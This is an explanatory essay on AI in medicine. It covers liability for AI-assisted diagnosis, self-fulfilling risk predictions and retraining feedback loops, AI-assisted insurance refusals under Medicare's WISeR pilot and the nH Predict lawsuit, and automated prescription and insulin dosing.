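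The radiologist's workflow also affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

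The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Reading the scan first may deserve some credit because it shows independent effort, but in Pesapane's experiment it did little to stop radiologists from adopting the AI's mistakes. Reading first could therefore protect the radiologist from lawsuits more than the patient from errors.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and needless follow-up tests. The experiments support the first part of his claim, but they didn't measure how radiologists respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Participants also gave their opinions alone after reading a short account, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides.

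### Suing the hospital or the maker

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, and NHS patients in England normally sue the hospital trust instead of the doctor. English hospital doctors therefore have less money at stake than one might infer from the invented liability rates, although a claim can still damage their reputations.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that introduces an accurate sepsis system, reduces physicians to checking its output and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but gives little guidance on making it effective. Giorgetti and colleagues fear that physicians without time to check properly will become a "liability sponge", much like Elish's moral crumple zone. If a patient is harmed in these circumstances, their lawyer should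 ask who set the workload. Froomkin and colleagues also expect patients to sue hospitals for not using a model once it is demonstrably better than physicians.

Claims against the maker usually rely on product liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules will continue to apply to older models, which many hospitals will use for years. The new directive does not apply in England, where it remains unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

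Under the directive, a patient has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed case of sepsis doesn't prove a defect, because even a model that works as advertised misses some cases. The family in the hip case would have a stronger claim, because the vendor had made its warning about beta-blockers hard to find.

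The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a physician should have overridden the model.

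Patients suing a hospital or physician for negligence won't get the same help. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some negligence claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Even that proposal excluded cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice, on the ground that they raise no special difficulties. Berz disagrees, because clinicians often can't see the biases or false correlations behind the advice. The family in the hip case might therefore find it easier to prove a claim against the vendor than against the hospital.

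## Predictions that change the outcomes they are judged by

Evaluators usually check how often a model is wrong by comparing its scores with what later happened to the patients. This works well as long as nobody acts on the scores. Once clinicians use the scores to decide who gets treatment, the outcomes depend partly on the model.

Computer scientists call this performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two hospital examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after going home, so the hospital steps in to prevent it. If this works, the prediction is self-defeating, and the model looks wrong in the records because the hospital acted on its prediction. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, and doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment for that reason. The patient's death then makes the prediction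 self-fulfilling, and the model looks right in the records.

A sepsis alert can change whether it is judged correct, because San Diego's definition of sepsis combines organ failure with tests and treatment that clinicians order. If a false alert leads a physician to order a blood culture and several days of antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, the alert counts as correct. A true alert counts as a false alarm if it leads to antibiotics early enough to prevent organ failure.

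### A worked example

Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into 100 at high risk of death and 100 at low risk. The hospital treats all of them, and 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die. Without treatment, 90 of the high-risk patients would have died.

Here the area under the curve is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had a higher risk score than the survivor, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With 80 deaths and 120 survivors, there are 9,600 pairs. In 4,800 of them the patient who died was high-risk and the survivor was low-risk. Another 4,000 pairs were tied, which adds 2,000. The area is 6,800 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.71.

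Now suppose the hospital stops treating high-risk patients because it considers treatment futile. Thirty more people die, but the area rises to 0.85 because the two groups' death rates now differ more. If the hospital instead gives high-risk patients a new treatment that cuts their deaths to 25, the area falls to 0.54.

| | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | All deaths | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
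| Everyone gets the usual treatment | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| High-risk patients get no treatment | 90 | 20 | 110 | 0.85 |
| High-risk patients get a new treatment | 25 | 20 | 45 | 0.54 |

A committee that looked only at the last column would keep the policy that killed 30 people and might scrap the one that saved 35.

The committee would do better to check calibration, which means comparing the predicted number of deaths with the actual number. The model predicted 60 deaths in the high-risk group, so either 90 or 25 would show that something had changed. But 90 deaths could also mean that the hospital had admitted sicker patients. If the committee concluded this and retrained the model on the new records, the model would correctly predict 90 deaths. It would have perfect calibration and an area under the curve of 0.85, but the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that works.

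### How an accurate model can do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when using a model can harm patients while the model still looks accurate. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, based on how fast their tumours are growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most. Those patients die even sooner, and the model still looks accurate.

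The proof covers a deliberately simple case. The model divides patients into two groups by a single feature. Before the hospital had the model, it treated either everyone or no one, and now it treats only one of the groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the area under the curve comes from that group. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital goes from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good prognosis, the policy always does harm and the area under the curve never falls.

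The area can also rise because patients benefit. This happens if a hospital that used to treat no one starts treating the patients with a good prognosis, and those patients do better. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing what the hospital did before. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even excellent results there can't rule out harm. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the area by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects weren't unusually strong.

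A second theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that hopes its model will save lives should therefore expect some of the predictions to become wrong.

Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and most risk scores have more than two values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, and their proof doesn't show how many models in use harm patients. It does show that a model's accuracy after deployment is weak evidence that it benefits patients, though American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring still focuses on accuracy.

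### Retraining on altered records

Retraining a model on recent patients, the obvious response when it becomes less accurate, can produce predictions that soon become wrong too. In the worked example, a model retrained after the new treatment arrived would put the high-risk group's risk of death at 25%. If the hospital gives the treatment only to patients whose risk is above 50%, no one in the group will get it, and 60 will die, as they did before the treatment arrived. The next retraining would correct the estimate and restart the cycle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly warns that a retrained model soon needs retraining again.

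Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so he doesn't get ECMO, and he dies. After several years of such refusals, a retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved greatly in the meantime, but the hospital's records can't show it, because none of these patients received it.

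ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on simulations in which Akhil Vaid and colleagues retrained models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, so it would raise more false alarms. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model to predict acute kidney injury and then built a new one to predict death, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model had learned from patients who looked likely to die but survived. When a hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

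These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how clinicians respond to a score and how well treatment works. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid wants hospitals to track every patient whose care a prediction has affected. Without such a record, people retraining a model can't tell which outcomes its predictions helped to produce.

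Accuracy figures from real hospitals are hard to interpret for the same reason. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of models sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records. Epic's index for end-of-life care had an area under the curve of 0.76 in these tests, compared with 0.89 in the company's own figures. The simplest explanation is that the model works less well in new hospitals. But the area could also have fallen because doctors acted on the scores and kept some high-risk patients alive, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

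### Withdrawing life support

Self-fulfilling predictions are most serious when a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest or a brain injury. Doctors predict that he won't recover, his family agrees to stop life support, and he dies. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* found that 71% of hospital deaths after brain injury at two Dutch trauma centres followed the withdrawal of treatment.

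Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The records look the same in both cases, so a doctor can't tell from them whether her prognosis was right. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue that ethicists have concentrated on the risk to the patient and given too little attention to this loss of knowledge.

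In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate whether patients who died could have recovered with full treatment, which the records don't show. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, where doctors might also have held back treatment. Small groups of specialists reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, but all of them did so in only 16%. At least one specialist put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases.

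These are opinions, and the specialists knew how each patient had died. They had also learned to make prognoses in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they may share the errors the study was meant to detect. About 26% of all the patients woke up and left hospital, and the figure would have been 86% if everyone in the disputed group could have done so. The share who could have recovered is surely much nearer 26%, but a model trained on these records would treat all those deaths as unavoidable. It would learn which patients doctors had given up on as well as which could not recover.

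Evidence from Germany is more reassuring. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors continued life support for at least four weeks. The researchers checked for four standard signs of severe brain damage, such as absent reflexes. In the first week, 18 patients had one sign, and five of them had a good outcome a year later. Another 15 had two or more signs, and one of them had a good outcome. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them had a good outcome.

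The result comes from only sixteen patients, so it is statistically compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. But studies in Italy and South Korea, where self-fulfilling predictions were less of a problem, also found no false predictions when two of the recommended signs agreed. If doctors wait, careful prognosis is probably much better than the worst reading of the American figures suggests. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a current trial of fever treatment that requires them to wait. With a few exceptions, such as irreversible organ failure, doctors may not withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours or later.

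*Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes a study that matched brain-injury patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support with similar patients whose doctors had continued it. The results suggested that a substantial share of those taken off life support might have survived and become partly independent had it continued. The researchers could make this comparison only because doctors had treated similar patients differently.

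### When everyone follows the score

That variation shrinks as machine assessment becomes standard. Suppose the model advises withholding treatment from the 100 high-risk patients. If the score only informs physicians, they might still treat 40 of them. About 24 of those 40 would die, compared with 54 of the 60 untreated patients, and someone reading the records could notice that treatment seems to help. The difference in death rates wouldn't prove that it does, because the physicians may have picked the strongest patients, but it would be a reason to investigate.

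If withholding treatment is the default, physicians might treat only two of the 100 patients. Whether one of the two lives or both die, nobody could learn much from the result. An autonomous system would treat none of them, leaving no treated patients to compare with the rest. Overrides are therefore useful to future patients as well as the current one, but negligence law discourages them once following the model is normal practice.

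Comparing hospitals may not reveal the error either. Doctors have always made self-fulfilling predictions, but they disagree with one another, so a hopeful doctor's patients can reveal that her colleague is too pessimistic. If hundreds of hospitals use the same company's model and threshold, they all withhold treatment from the same kind of patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly warns that predictions about life support will have a wider influence on outcomes as more doctors use AI.

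A hospital can store every score its software produces, which gives software an advantage over a pessimistic doctor. A strict threshold also lets the hospital compare similar patients who were treated differently. Patients with a 9% and an 11% chance of survival are nearly alike, but under the ECMO rule only the second group gets the machine. If that group does much better, the threshold is probably too high. But the hospital learns little from this comparison about patients with a 2% chance, and the comparison fails if staff adjust borderline scores to get a patient treated.

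### Keeping a comparison

The most reliable remedy is a randomised trial. In a cluster-randomised trial, some wards, hospitals or clinicians get the model and others don't, and researchers compare what happens to the patients. In the worked example, they would find 110 deaths per 200 patients with the harmful policy and 80 without it, whatever the model's area under the curve. The trials of AI Consult in Kenya and of AI-supported mammography in Sweden show that health services can run randomised studies of such systems.

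Balcarcel and colleagues support such trials but list their drawbacks. Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and some trials may be unethical. The ethical objection is weak while nobody knows whether the model helps. It becomes stronger once the model is the standard of care, because the comparison hospitals would be departing from accepted practice, so the best time for a trial is before then. Few health systems switch on a model everywhere on the same day, so randomly choosing which hospitals go first would add little cost.

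Care continues to change after a trial ends, so a hospital could keep a small group of patients whose scores are calculated and stored but not shown to anyone. If the group included 50 of every 1,000 high-risk patients, and clinicians treated them as they did before the model, about 30 (60%) would die, compared with 90% of the patients denied treatment because of their scores. The hospital would soon see a difference this large, but a smaller harm could take years to detect.

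A comparison group treated without the model raises the clearest ethical problem when the model works. If high scores lead to the new treatment that cuts deaths from 60% to 25%, leaving out 50 high-scoring patients would mean 17 or 18 more deaths. The hospital should have a good reason to start such a group and a rule for stopping once the benefit is clear. The comparison could also make the model look more useful than it is if clinicians have become worse at working without it. With life support, a fair comparison would mean continuing treatment for some patients despite a score that predicts a poor outcome. That could prolong suffering, so families would still need to be able to stop treatment based on what the patient would have wanted.

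A third remedy is for the model to estimate the risk of death under each treatment option instead of giving a single risk. For the high-risk group, it would show a 60% risk of death with the usual treatment and 90% without it. A doctor who saw both numbers would be much less likely to call the treatment futile than one who saw only that the patient was high-risk.

A model that takes account of its own effects still needs the right goal. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that such models can be much more accurate, but that a rule which maximises accuracy may lead to too much or too little treatment. In the worked example, a prediction that every high-risk patient will die is right 60 times in 100 if the hospital treats them and 90 times if it doesn't, so withholding treatment makes the prediction more accurate.

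These models also need data on patients who had each treatment. If the hospital has always treated its high-risk patients, its records contain no untreated ones from whom a model could learn the 90% figure. The best data come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers have to assume that they know every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how hard it can be to separate a model's effects from other changes, for example when a second model or a new standard of care leads doctors to treat patients who had no alert.

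*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a simpler correction, giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works as long as there are enough patients whose care the predictions did not influence. A hospital that wants to retrain its models safely has to make sure there are such patients, which is much easier to arrange before every ward follows the score.

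## Machine assessment as the default in insurance coverage and prescribing

If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, the operation may never take place, and the insurer's records won't show that the patient needed it. Wrong treatment in hospital, by contrast, leaves a record of what happened.

A machine assessment is the default in practice if it takes effect unless someone acts, and acting means giving up time, money or standing. The default matters because overriding it is hard. If a patient could reverse a refusal by pressing a button, a wrong refusal would do little harm.

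A patient has reason to contest a refusal if her chance of winning, multiplied by what the treatment is worth to her, is larger than the value she puts on the time and trouble of contesting it. If an injection is worth $600 to her and she has a 50% chance of winning, she should contest the refusal only if she values that time and trouble at less than $300. An insurer can therefore make its refusals last without making them more accurate, because a slow website or an unanswered phone also makes them harder to contest. If she needs permission before treatment, the insurer can refuse her in effect by not answering.

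### How a request moves through Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare let doctors perform most procedures without getting approval first. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS hired a technology company to review approval requests in each state.

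CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lays out the process:

1. The doctor sends a request and the patient's records to the company, either directly or through Medicare's regional claims processor.
2. The company checks the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules, with the help of AI.
3. The company can approve the request without any clinician looking at it. If it intends to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case.
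4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.
5. She can also treat the patient anyway, submit a claim and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay.

Asking for permission is officially optional. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, explains that if doctors don't ask, the same company reviews their claims after the treatment, and Medicare pays or refuses according to the company's decision. A doctor who doesn't ask therefore risks going unpaid or leaving the patient with the bill.

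The companies use different software. Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma. In BBC Science Focus's *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, Jeremy Friese, who runs the company, says its AI "can only be used to say yes." He says it approves a request at once if the records meet Medicare's requirements, and otherwise passes it to a nurse or doctor.

This is a real safeguard, but the AI still influences refusals. The reviewer sees only the requests that the software could not approve, so she has a reason to be suspicious before she opens the file. She also hasn't met the patient, so she lacks independent information like Adam Hart had when he saw the catheter. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that busy clinicians will defer to the AI.

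### What the companies earn from a refusal

CMS pays each company a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. If a procedure normally costs Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is 10% (an invented figure), each refusal that stands would earn the company up to $100, and each approval nothing. CMS subtracts a little for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and takes the payment back if the doctor wins an appeal.

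Critics say this rewards companies for denying care. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS replies that companies have an incentive to get each decision right the first time, because CMS monitors refusals and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot. CMS also adjusts payments for the quality of a company's work, including how often the company has to reverse its decisions.

The quality adjustment looks too small to deter wrong refusals on its own. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. They show that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Even after the full cut, a company that wrongly increased its lasting refusals by 12% would earn about 1% more than before (1.12 × 0.9 ≈ 1.01). The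 threat of losing the contract is a stronger deterrent, if CMS detects the wrong refusals.

Wrongful refusals may be hard to detect because the payment formula counts a refusal as a saving whether the treatment was useless or the patient needed it and gave up. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former climber in Seattle, told BBC Science Focus that Medicare had refused an injection for his back pain three times. He eventually offered to pay for it himself, at a cost of up to $600. If a patient does this and never appeals, the formula still counts the refusal as a saving.

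### Refusals and delays in the first months

In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Newsweek, November 2026), Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, adds data from hospitals in Washington. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, summarises a Washington Post investigation. CMS's target for a routine reply is three days.

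| State and company | What happened in early 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | Approved about 62% of requests on the first try | HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved from January to March | EFF |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Took 15 to 20 days on average to answer the University of Washington's hospitals | Senator Cantwell's office |
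| New Jersey, Genzeon | Had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Arizona, Zyter | Had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it on 27 February | Hanson |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Missed an extended deadline of 5 February for opening its online portal | Hanson |

Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, according to EFF. It is hard to judge accuracy from this figure without knowing how many of the refusals were justified. According to BBC Science Focus, Virtix said it may refuse a request when documents are missing, and that doctors can then resubmit it. But Yasamin Alazawi, who submits requests for a surgical practice in Washington, said the reasons given for refusals often did not match the doctor's findings, and that every appeal by her practice had succeeded.

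Delays do harm even if the final decision is right. Senator Maria Cantwell's office describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The company refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection. In the hospital survey, procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange took four to eight weeks.

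Many of these problems came from a rushed launch rather than bad predictions. Genzeon told CMS it took full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. Innovaccer's choice shows that an unfinished system doesn't have to make patients wait. If every request counted as approved after three days without an answer, companies would have a strong reason to clear their backlogs. Some doctors would get paid for useless procedures during a backlog, but Medicare could audit their claims later.

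### Did the pilot remove waste?

There is a good case for checking some treatments in advance. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient as well as waste money, and CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. When an earlier scheme required permission for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, its evaluators found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS says it chose services for WISeR that patients can usually wait for, and it lets doctors ask for a faster answer when waiting could endanger a patient.

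WISeR has reduced the number of procedures. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain were 15.0% below the expected level, and the other services were 19.5% below it. Neprash said she and Barnett could not yet tell whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care.

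Someone could find out by following refused patients and recording their pain, opioid use and any later surgery. CMS plans to monitor some of these outcomes. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* gives one example of why it should, from a New Jersey doctor who said that a patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time permission arrived for a back procedure.

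CMS has also started to exempt doctors from review if the company approves at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), the exemptions were due to begin in Washington in July, but many doctors will find 90% hard to reach. The exemption is sensible because it makes payment the default again for doctors who have shown they follow the rules. It works less well if wrong refusals keep such doctors below the threshold.

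The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before launching it. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee approved a bill that would stop its funding. In November, WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law that was due to expire on 11 December.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

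Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to traditional Medicare, and have used prior authorisation for years. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* recounts the best-known lawsuit about their use of prediction, which concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

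His estate sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company stopped paying because of nH Predict, a model that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. They say that patients who appealed such refusals won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

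The alleged 90% rate applies only to refusals that patients appealed, though some reports have called it a "90% error rate". People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower. Even a much lower share could matter a great deal. On the alleged figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. If only a tenth of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, 998 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, about 55 times as many as won it back.

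HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the model, set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the model set the default even if a human made every decision. On a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. An employee who thought a patient needed three more days would have had to risk discipline to approve them.

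Evidence from outside the lawsuit is less specific but still troubling. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Doctors and patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Federal investigators found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing care refusals that naviHealth had handled, compared with about 95% of appealed nursing care refusals overall. This small difference gives little reason to think that nH Predict was unusually inaccurate. Insurers seem to refuse a lot of nursing care that they can't defend refusing, whether or not they use the model.

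In February 2025, the federal judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients and failed to act in good faith. The contracts said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling allowed them to try to prove the central allegations but did not establish them. UnitedHealth has continued to defend the case, and its rival Humana faces a similar one.

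### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its conclusion solely on data about a group of patients. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.

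These laws rightly treat refusals and approvals differently, because a wrong refusal can leave the patient without treatment, whereas a wrong approval usually costs the insurer one payment. Their reach is limited, however, because states can't regulate traditional Medicare and have little power over Medicare Advantage or employers that insure their own staff. For example, the laws in Texas and Arizona don't bind the companies that review requests there for CMS under WISeR.

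The laws may secure only a doctor's signature, depending on how insurers organise the work. Cigna patients are suing over the company's PxDx system, which they allege let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. In October 2026 they asked a California court to let the case proceed on behalf of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The physician with 200 patients on her Monday list could not oversee the model with six seconds for each. A doctor whose name is on every refusal but who has only one second for each claim has even less chance of doing so.

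SB 1120 would forbid refusals that a doctor reviews for only a second, since nobody can consider a patient's history that quickly. But the law sets no minimum time, and a patient who receives a refusal can't see how long the doctor spent on it. Regulators could learn more by tracking how long each insurer's reviewers take, how often they disagree with the software, and how often patients win appeals. A reviewer who agrees with 999 of every 1,000 proposed refusals might have excellent software, but if patients win most of their appeals, she probably isn't checking its proposals.

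### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient answers questions about her health and the drug, and the system either renews the prescription or refers her to a physician. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes injections, opioids and other controlled drugs.

Physicians must approve Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the system can send later renewals to the pharmacy without a clinician first approving each one. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in May. Utah's medical board had called for the pilot's suspension in April, saying that it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk." The state agencies in charge refused, citing the safeguards in the agreement.

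The first phase is a useful test, but 250 cases can't rule out uncommon errors. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctronic said before the launch that its treatment plans had matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but this is the company's own figure and comes from a different task. Urgent care patients have a new problem, whereas the main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last one. For example, a patient's kidney function may have worsened enough to make a previously safe dose unsafe.

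A physician may notice such a change because a renewal gives her a reason to order a blood test or see the patient. But some physicians sign renewals without looking at the chart, so a fair comparison would measure the system against what physicians actually do. Utah could make that comparison by mixing the system's proposed renewals with ordinary ones and asking independent physicians to judge both.

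### Insulin within a clinician's limits

Many people with type 2 diabetes start long-acting insulin at a low dose and raise it every few days until their morning blood sugar reaches a target. Calculating each new dose is simple, but a clinic may see them only every few weeks or months, so some spend a long time on too little insulin. Too much is also dangerous, because very low blood sugar can cause seizures or death.

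The randomised trial that Medical Economics cites tested whether a voice assistant could speed this up. Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford gave 16 patients a smart speaker that asked for their readings and told them how much insulin to take, following a plan that a clinician had chosen. Another 16 adjusted their doses with their clinic in the usual way. The first group reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Over half of the second group hadn't reached theirs when the trial ended after eight weeks. Blood sugar came under control in 13 patients with the assistant and four without it.

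The difference is large, but the trial was too small to show that the system is safe. If the system caused a severe low in one patient in 20, there would still be a 44% chance that none of 16 patients had one. The trial also tested quick against slow adjustment more than it tested a machine's judgement against a physician's. A nurse who phoned every patient daily might have done as well, but few clinics could afford one.

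UpDoc, the insulin system that the Hindustan Times column describes, follows the same principle. It works within limits that a clinician sets and can send a patient for help instead of giving a dose.

### Which defaults are easiest to justify

| | Can someone undo an error? | Who may gain from it? | How hard is it to contest? | What is the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Treatment can come later, but not the lost weeks | The company, if it wrongly refuses | The doctor can resubmit, but may wait weeks | The doctor treats, and Medicare checks some claims |
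| nH Predict, as alleged | Often not, since lost rehabilitation is hard to make up | The insurer | The patient must appeal while ill or pay for care | Clinicians decide when the patient is ready |
| Utah renewals | Usually, by stopping the drug | Doctronic, if more renewals bring more income | Easy for a patient with a physician | A physician renews, or the patient runs out |
| Insulin dosing | Usually, at the next reading, but a severe low can kill | Nobody obvious | The patient can call the clinic before taking the dose | Slower adjustment |

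Machine assessment is easiest to justify in insulin dosing. The patient measures her blood sugar anyway, so she usually notices a poor dose within a day or two and has a strong reason to act. With nH Predict, as the plaintiffs describe it, a patient who can barely walk has to fight an insurer that saves money if she gives up. A model with the same error rate would do far more harm in that situation.

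The table also suggests what a system should do when it is unsure. An insulin system can stop and send the patient to a clinician, because her previous dose is usually safe for another day. A coverage system that stops protects the payer's money but leaves the patient without treatment. It should therefore approve an uncertain request unless the treatment itself is risky or the doctor has a record of improper claims.

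Access to care is a strong reason for automation where patients have no physician. Doctronic's founders argue that the greatest risk is to keep relying on a health system that can't meet demand. Suppose 1,000 people need a prescription renewed, and physicians can see only 900 in time and get 1% of those renewals wrong. Nine patients then get a wrong renewal, and 100 run out of medicine. An AI system that serves all 1,000 but gets 2% wrong makes 20 mistakes. The system does less harm overall unless a wrong renewal is more than about nine times as bad as running out.

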